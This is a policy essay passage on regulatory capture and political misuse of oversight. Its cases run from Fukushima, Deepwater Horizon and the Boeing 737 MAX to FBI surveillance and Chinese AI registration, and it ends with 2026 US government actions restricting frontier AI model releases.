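Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which inspected reactors, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the two kinds of work during their careers. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

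Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission and gave it the legal power to demand documents. In July 2012 the commission reported that the accident was man-made and caused by collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, and it used the term "regulatory capture". The regulators and the company had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but neither had made sure the problem was fixed.

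The commission found that, years before the accident, regulators told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of all power because it was unlikely. The regulators then asked the companies to write the justification for leaving it out. The safety agency did not respond to several requests for evidence of this, so the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

This comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything in the American nuclear record. The regulators decided against a safety measure, the decision benefited the companies, and a document shows that the companies helped to produce the official reason for it. Capture was still not the whole explanation. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) from a separate government-appointed committee also examined the operator's competence, the emergency response, and how far Japanese practice matched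 international standards.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. This reform seems to have held better than most. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the new rules. One refusal doesn't prove that the authority is independent, but a captured regulator would probably have avoided refusing.

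Moving an agency does not necessarily change how it works. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), in a ten-year review, describes "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a pass is treated as a guarantee of safety. The operator then has little reason to look for dangers the authority forgot to list. The authority can instead set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. This requires a regulator with enough expertise to judge the operator's methods, or the operator ends up judging them itself.

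### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service, created in 1982 inside the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), given to Congress, describes how these jobs interfered with each other. Politicians wanted the lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, and over many years this pressure led the agency to put both ahead of safety.

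In 2008 the department's inspector general also reported on misconduct in the royalty-in-kind programme, under which companies paid the government in oil instead of cash. Between 2002 and 2006 nearly a third of the programme's staff accepted gifts from oil companies they did business with, according to a memo that the Center for Effective Government quotes. In *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* (2008), the inspector general said that most of the programme's employees took no part in the misconduct and may not have known about it.

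A second investigation is more relevant to safety, because it concerned inspectors. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010) reported that staff at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and places in shooting contests. Two inspectors flew to a college football game on a private plane with a manager from an offshore company. When an oil company employee asked one inspector about bribes, the inspector wrote that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The investigators also found that an inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms in June and July 2008 while negotiating a job with that company.

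All of these employees had received annual ethics training, but hardly any had reported a gift. The dismissal of a supervisor in New Orleans in January 2007 seems to have stopped most of the gift-taking. One former inspector said that taking gifts, which had been accepted until then, quickly became unacceptable. That is encouraging for anyone designing a gift ban, since enforcement worked within months. But Kendall worried more about how easily people moved between the agency and the companies. The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," and many of the people involved had known each other since childhood.

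The investigators did not show that any gift had led to a lenient inspection, and prosecutors declined to bring a case. None of the misconduct the investigators described involved the rig that exploded on 20 April 2010.

That rig was the Deepwater Horizon, which was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico for the oil company BP. Eleven crew members died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. Graham and Reilly, who led the presidential commission on the disaster, traced most of the mistakes to bad management by BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement supplier Halliburton. The crew had run a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether the cement seal holds. The test showed that the seal had failed, but the crew misread it as a success. No federal regulation specified how to perform such a test or what counted as passing.

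The agency had no rules about pressure tests because it lacked money and expertise. The National Commission report (2011) also blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which had resisted stronger oversight or failed to support it. If that is right, capture happened largely above the agency, among the people who set its budget and powers, so replacing every inspector in Louisiana would not have produced the missing rules.

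The Interior Secretary announced the agency's break-up within a month of the explosion. By late 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety, and a separate office collected royalties. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the decision to public and political attitudes after the spill. The decision came too early to be based on the commission's findings, which appeared in January 2011. The commission went further, asking Congress to create the safety authority by statute and give its head a fixed term that would not end with a presidency. Congress never did so, and the separation therefore depended on orders that any later secretary could revoke.

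On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum revoked it. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, put leasing and safety back into one bureau and left royalty collection separate. It gives serious reasons for the change: the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, their staff often worked in the same buildings, and the safety rules written after 2010, including stricter standards for blowout preventers, stay in force. The order also says that reviews attributed the disaster to the companies' operations, not the agency's organisation.

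That last point is only partly true. Graham and Reilly did blame the companies first, but they also said that the agency's conflicting duties had damaged safety and that the remedy was an independent regulator. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the old system have also warned about the merger, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers asked for an investigation.

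It's too early to say whether safety has suffered. The department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in its *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, and a merger doesn't by itself weaken any rules. But three weeks after the order, the department proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). At the end of August, the new bureau's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials may lawfully take such jobs, and a job offer doesn't show that anyone changed a decision. But Giacona had been in charge of both leasing and safety, which no one person would have been under the old structure.

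### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. For a large company the process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which safety regulations the design must meet.
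2. The FAA decides which findings it will make itself and which it will leave to the company.
3. Inside the company, a unit of authorised representatives examines the designs and test results. These people are on the company's payroll but act for the FAA.
4. They sign that the parts assigned to them comply, and the FAA issues the certificate.

Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed these representatives individually and dealt with them directly. Under a system introduced in 2005, the company runs its own unit of representatives and chooses the members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen.

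Delegation can make the side payments in Laffont and Tirole's model unnecessary, because the people who find the evidence already work for the company.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fly so much like earlier 737s that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training turned out to be necessary. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In 2016 engineers made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

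The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more, making 346 in all.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, gives the fullest account. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with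 Boeing against the FAA's own specialists.

Democratic staff wrote that report, so readers may reasonably want a second opinion. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from the United States and nine other jurisdictions found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The problem was that Boeing could decide what the FAA needed to know about a new and critical function. The panel did not ask for an end to delegation, and the House committee's evidence did not show that every delegated finding was unsound.

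Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit. Managers who pressure a member face penalties, as do companies that hide safety-critical information. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react, which had proved wrong for MCAS. The act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

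The reform has partly held. In 2022, after Boeing asked for more time, Congress waived one of the act's deadlines for two later versions of the MAX. In February 2024, an expert group set up under the act reported that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that weak FAA enforcement had contributed. The FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, but began sharing this work with Boeing again in September 2025.

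### Did we only pick the failures?

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. Studying only regulators whose industries had disasters makes closeness to industry seem to cause disasters, even if most regulators are just as close and nothing happens. Airline travel is a counterexample. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, and it has relied on manufacturers' employees for generations. Yet from February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, while the airlines carried billions of passengers.

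Aviation's safety record shows that an industry can be safe even when its regulator is close to it. One reason is that airlines and manufacturers want safe aircraft anyway, since a crash is public, traceable to a company, and frightening to customers. Better engines, simulators and collision warnings also helped, so we can't credit the record to any single institution. Still, two features of the system deserve much of the credit, and neither depends on the FAA keeping its distance from companies.

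The first is that a separate body investigates accidents. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may have to criticise the government department that approved the aircraft or the route. The board can't write rules or impose fines. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and the FAA has to respond within 90 days. Manufacturers and airlines can contribute engineers to an investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides on the cause. The board found fault with the FAA over the missing bolts, which the FAA might not have done if it had investigated itself.

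Aviation also collects reports of mistakes, usually without punishing the people who report them. The FAA tried to run such a system itself in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. A pilot or controller who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing anything. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents get no protection. Investigators can therefore learn from thousands of near misses instead of waiting for crashes.

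The long run of safety ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that existing records showed more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA had not acted on those records. Collecting warnings is of little use unless somebody has the job of reading them and the authority to respond.

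Graham and Reilly noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate per hour worked in offshore drilling among a group of countries including Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia, but reported the fewest injuries. That mismatch suggests that American companies were not reporting many of their injuries. Britain had moved offshore safety regulation out of its energy department after an explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had given it to a separate authority in 2004. The difference in death rates fits the view that separating safety regulation in this way helps, but it is suggestive at best, because the group is small and the countries' seas and companies differ.

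### Where AI differs

Aviation too has only a couple of makers of large airliners, so a small number of companies doesn't rule out good oversight. But many airlines fly the same aircraft, and they can complain about a defect without depending on the manufacturer's goodwill to survive. In the Gulf, Kendall counted about 130 oil companies and 4,000 platforms, enough for an inspector to notice that one operator was worse than the rest. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each builds and tests its systems in its own way. An AI incident database would struggle to keep companies anonymous, because a description of the model would usually identify its developer. It could still protect the employee who made the report, which is probably more important.

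AI models change quickly, which makes prior approval harder. Certification of Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years, yet officials who needed to know about a late change to one function did not learn of it. AI developers can alter a model in a week, after testing has ended. Regulators would have to specify in each approval which changes require a new test, and usually only the developer would know that a change had been made. However, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, whereas the MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The developer cannot recall copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

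AI also has few agreed tests. An aircraft engineer can consult regulations on how much load a wing must bear. Frontier models have no comparable standard for how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or for how hard testers must try to get that help before concluding that the model can't give it. The crew at Macondo had much the same problem when they ran the right test without any official definition of a pass. A regulator could set the test method and define a pass before seeing a model's results, so that neither the regulator nor the developer could adjust the standard to fit them. But the regulator would have to revise the tests often, and each revision would give companies another chance to weaken them.

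## How political leaders turn oversight against critics and rivals

A test without a fixed pass mark is also useful to politicians, because an official can use it to hold up a critic's product for as long as the government likes. Nobody has to give an order. Informal pressure works roughly as follows, taking as an example Halden, the imaginary developer that needed an oversight office's approval to release a model:

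1. Halden depends on officials' goodwill. Each week of delay costs it $20 million.
2. The criteria are vague or secret. The office approves models whose risks are "acceptable", so it could defend either answer.
3. An official signals a wish without ordering anything. An adviser to the head of government mentions to Halden's lobbyist that the model is rather unfair about the government's record.
4. Halden complies by retraining the model to be kinder.
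5. No decision exists for a court to review. The office approves the model, and on paper the adviser never asked for anything.

The threat doesn't have to be very believable. Suppose Halden thinks ignoring the remark carries only a 10 per cent risk of a ten-week delay. The expected cost is still 0.1 × 10 weeks × $20 million a week = $20 million. If retraining costs $1 million, Halden will retrain, even though the adviser was probably just grumbling. Companies can also guess what a government wants and comply before anyone hints at it, which leaves no evidence.

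### American surveillance and the Church Committee

In 1975 the US Senate appointed a committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee's final report of April 1976 described how presidents of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, had obtained political information from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Roosevelt had the FBI record the names of people who sent the White House telegrams opposing his defence policy. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. The Internal Revenue Service kept intelligence files on about 11,000 people and groups, and opened some investigations for political reasons.

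The second step, vague criteria, mattered most in these cases. The FBI could open a file on anyone it considered "subversive", and no statute defined the term. The other steps took place inside the government. The FBI's leaders wanted the president's goodwill, a president could ask for a favour without a formal order, and the people in the files couldn't challenge them because they didn't know about them.

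For 30 years, three telegraph companies also gave the government copies of international telegrams without a court order. In 1947 they sought and received assurances from the defence secretary that the government would protect them from prosecution. Once they had broken the law at the government's request, they depended on its goodwill to stay out of court.

Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to authorise surveillance for foreign intelligence. The government must generally show the court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). This replaced the label "subversive" with a legal standard applied by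 a judge. But the judge hears only the government's side, and the target usually never learns of the surveillance.

From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down about a dozen applications out of more than 30,000. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict the court is, because the government often revises an application when a judge objects. A more serious weakness was that a president could bypass the court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush secretly authorised surveillance inside the United States without its approval. Congress did not authorise such surveillance by statute until 2007, in a temporary law that it replaced in 2008 with a provision known as Section 702.

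### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A court approves the general procedures once a year but not the individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies also get that message. The FBI could then search its share of the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

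In May 2023 the government released an April 2022 court opinion that disclosed about 278,000 improper FBI searches. *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) describes searches for people who took part in the 2020 George Floyd protests, people allegedly connected to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The analyst who searched for the donors thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found enough evidence of this for only eight of the search terms. Another opinion, released in July 2023, revealed improper searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief, according to EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023).

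None of this shows that a political leader ordered a search. Justice Department lawyers blamed many of the violations on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rule, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Staff could also run thousands of searches at once, so a single mistake could add thousands to the total. Most of the 278,000 were therefore probably errors. However, the people they searched for included protesters and a politician's donors, much like the people in the files the Church Committee found. Nobody outside the FBI had to approve a search in advance, and a leader who wanted information about opponents could have used such a system to get it.

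The FBI changed its system in 2021 so that searches left out Section 702 messages unless the user chose to include them. In 2024 Congress required prior approval from a supervisor or lawyer for every search about an American, and a Justice Department audit afterwards. Official figures show that the number of searches fell sharply. Most of the rise in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign hackers.

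| Year | FBI searches using terms that identify Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Compliance improved as well. In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers examined 9,089 searches and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. Of these violations, 37 were typing errors in the search term, and only 18 were searches that lacked a sufficient factual reason. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' findings and didn't check individual searches. Some witnesses worried that agents were avoiding searches they ought to make, since colleagues talked about "FISA jail" for anyone who broke the rules.

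The compliance rate also covers only the searches that the FBI's computers recorded. In August 2024 the Justice Department discovered a filter that let agents choose people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages, without the system logging this as a search. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the number of violations committed with this filter remains unknown. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) judged the privacy risk minimal, because the filter mostly narrowed the results of an earlier search. They could both be right, but agents used the filter for months after Congress had ordered an audit of every search about an American, and the auditors could not count the unlogged searches.

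### Who checks the political searches?

Under the 2024 law, the FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians, candidates, political organisations and journalists, and political appointees may not take part in approving them. The FBI told the inspector general that its director was its only political appointee. Dan Bongino, a political commentator who had not been a career FBI employee, became deputy director in March 2025, but he counted as a career executive because of how the FBI had appointed him. The inspector general found no violation of the ban, but Bongino's appointment shows that the ban does not stop a president's ally from holding the approving post. Bongino declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

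The FBI's sensitive searches, a category that also includes religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, growing much faster than its searches about Americans overall. This doesn't prove misuse, since the FBI may search for a politician's name because foreign hackers have attacked that politician. Someone independent would have to review the searches to determine whether any were misuse.

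The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board exists partly for this purpose. Congress gave it five seats and allowed no more than three members from one party. In January 2025 Trump removed all three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum to make formal decisions. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. In April 2026, when Williams was still the only member, the board's staff issued the report on Section 702. The report notes that it was not voted on by a quorum of the board.

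The staff concluded that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. The inspector general had found broadly the same, so the removals did not necessarily change the conclusion. But in 2023 the three Democrats had formed a majority, over Williams's dissent, in favour of making the FBI get a court's permission before using Americans' names as search terms. By 2026 these three, who had pressed for the strongest check on such searches, were gone.

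Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who regulated mortgage lenders, to serve temporarily as director of national intelligence. In 2025 Pulte had asked the Justice Department to investigate several of Trump's critics over their mortgages, and they had denied wrongdoing. The choice mattered to legislators because the director helps decide what the intelligence agencies collect under Section 702.

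Collection continued because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire, which Sledge says will happen on 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill or require a warrant for searches about Americans. Supporters of renewal can point out that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used Section 702 information. This shows how much the government relies on the collection, but it is little evidence of whether the FBI needs to search it for information about Americans without a warrant.

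### A regulator, an insurer and the gun lobby

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 30 May 2024, is a much clearer example of informal pressure. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, soon after a school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, she mentioned technical violations that were common in the industry and indicated that the agency would be less interested in them if Lloyd's stopped dealing with gun groups.

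In April Vullo published letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and in May Lloyd's announced it would end the insurance linked to the group.

If the NRA's account is right, Vullo had leverage over Lloyd's because it had broken rules that others were breaking too, and she could choose whom to pursue. Lloyd's had little reason to complain about an offer of leniency. The matter reached court only because the target was a different organisation, the NRA, which had a grievance and lawyers to pursue it.

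The Court held unanimously that the lower court had been wrong to dismiss the NRA's claim, because the group had plausibly alleged a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA", the Court wrote in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*, but could not threaten regulated companies with enforcement to punish or suppress the group's advocacy. The justices relied on *Bantam Books*, a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that had pressured distributors not to carry books it found objectionable, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains.

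The Court held that regulators could not use enforcement to silence the NRA, even though some of the insurance products linked to the group were illegal in New York. Regulators could still enforce insurance law against those products. The Court did not decide whether Vullo had actually coerced anyone, because at that stage of a lawsuit judges assume that the plausible factual claims in the complaint are true.

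The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) notes that persuasion is hard to tell from coercion. The Court looked at the official's words and tone, whether the official had regulatory power, whether the message mentioned bad consequences, and whether the listener took it as a threat. No single factor is decisive. Halden's case would be harder than the NRA's because the adviser has no formal power over approvals and mentioned no consequences, and because Halden would have to testify against a government whose approval it will need again next year.

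Later rulings show that a victory on principle may achieve little. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was clear when they acted, and ordered the dismissal of the remaining claims, according to the Standing for Freedom Center's *Supreme Court Says New York Can't Coerce Companies to Cut Ties*. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a case about federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The plaintiffs couldn't sufficiently link that pressure to the removal of their own posts, because the companies had their own reasons for moderating content. An AI developer that changes a model under official pressure will nearly always be able to offer another reason too.

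*Vullo* also covers only pressure aimed at speech. An official who used the same hints to get a cheaper government contract from a developer might break other laws, but *Vullo* would not help the developer.

### Registering generative AI in China

China's government openly makes political demands of AI developers through the same procedure it uses for safety. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet.

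In practice, a developer tests its own model, writes up the results and applies to the administration's provincial office. Officials there put their own questions to the model before passing the application to the national office. By the end of March 2025 the administration had registered 346 services.

China's measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or violence. They also require developers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. An official can therefore refuse a model to protect the Communist Party from criticism, as well as for reasons that almost any government would accept.

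A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, turned these aims into tests. It lists 31 risks, including political ones as well as bias, leaked trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second list, which includes acceptable questions about politics and history. A developer therefore can't pass simply by making the model avoid politics.

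The rules give precise numbers but define their categories vaguely. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which answer damages the country's image, so a cautious developer will censor more than the rules demand. This second step matters most in the Chinese case because the government has no need to hint at what it wants, though it can still enforce a vague rule more strictly against one company than another. In September 2025, CAISI, the US testing body, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading official narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but its result is what one would expect from the rules.

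Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that China began with light registration and hardened it into licensing, and that American review before release would "inevitably" become a political tool as well. The claim about China is largely right. Its 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let companies register within ten working days of launch. For generative AI, regulators later withheld approval until a model satisfied them, which is de facto licensing even though the measures describe it as registration.

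China's political demands were in the 2023 measures from the start, rather than being added later to a neutral safety procedure, and an agency that already censored the internet enforced them. China therefore shows that a safety procedure can carry political control when the law requires it, but it is weaker evidence about a country whose courts can strike down such a law. Loesel proposes that American developers share models with CAISI voluntarily. That avoids giving the government a formal veto, but it doesn't remove informal pressure, because developers can still depend on the government's goodwill and officials can still hint at what they want.

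### Should elected leaders direct regulators at all?

There is a serious argument against putting regulators out of politicians' reach. AI policy involves choices about how much risk to accept and who should bear it, and voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that presidential control can make agencies more responsive to the public and make it clearer whom voters should hold responsible. An agency that answers to no elected leader may instead come to serve the industry it regulates.

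The Church Committee's own evidence gives this view some support. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until 1972, and presidents were wary of removing him. The FBI itself initiated much of the worst conduct the committee found. It tried for years to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation, and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Attorneys general who were supposed to supervise the FBI often failed to ask what it was doing. Closer control by elected leaders might have stopped some of this, though some leaders were asking the FBI for favours at the time.

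So political direction is legitimate in principle, and what matters is the kind of direction. Three questions separate most of the cases:

- Did the leader give the direction in writing, where the public could see it?
- Does it rest on a purpose that the law gives the regulator?
- Would it apply in the same way to an ally of the government?

| Direction | Public and in writing | Lawful purpose | Same for an ally |
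|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's 2025 order to speed up nuclear licensing | Yes | Largely, since Congress had asked for less restrictive regulation | Yes, it covers all applicants |
| Vullo's offer to Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged it | No | No | No |
| Johnson's request for checks on Goldwater's staff | No | No | No |
| China's political content rules | Yes | Yes, under Chinese law | No, since praise of the government passes and criticism fails |

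The nuclear order may still be bad policy, but voters and Congress can see it and argue about it. The Chinese rules show that publication and legality aren't enough, because a legislature can write favouritism into the law.

The third question is the most important and the hardest to answer, because an official can usually find some difference between the ally and the critic. If a president tells the regulator to inspect the largest developer first, the direction could be sensible even if the developer's founder is a critic. The best evidence would then be how the regulator treats the next-largest developer. Disputes over the American government's orders against Anthropic in 2026 raise the same problem. Some directions have to stay secret for a while, for example if they would reveal how to attack a model. A leader can still write down the reason at the time and give it to a court or a congressional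 committee. This takes a few minutes, so outsiders are entitled to be suspicious if no record exists.

Removals are harder to judge, because voters might expect a president to replace the officials who set energy policy with supporters. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's job is to tell Congress and the public when the president's own agencies go too far. If the president may dismiss members at will for criticizing those agencies, the president can control how much of that criticism Congress and the public hear.

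## Government control of frontier model releases in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It issued a legal order to Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute, and made a request to OpenAI two weeks later. Both actions came within four weeks of an executive order that had promised a voluntary review.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

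President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after he cancelled the signing of an earlier draft. It concerns models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Under the order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works roughly like this:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), design a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities.
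2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

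The order limits the government's head start over the partners to 30 days, but it does not limit how long the partners may then have the model before the public does.

In his executive order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks had secured this wording to avoid what he considered regulatory capture by the biggest laboratories, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June. But the disclaimer only limits what officials can do under one section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and a third, standard in executive orders, gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The disclaimer therefore gave developers little protection from compulsory review if officials could find the power to impose it in another statute.

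The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also described a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June, which told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government was thus becoming both a reviewer of these models and an eager customer for them, a milder version of the double role that Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission.

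### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending computer systems.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*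 (2026).

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly about semiconductors bound for China. The letters take effect without a public rule, which suits a government that has learned of a specific danger and wants to act the same day.

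The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both had weak points:

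- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights.
- Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.
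- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent.

A company that uses Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Courts are usually reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies, so officials may be able to use the same legal theory again before any judge has ruled on it.

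### The reported bypass

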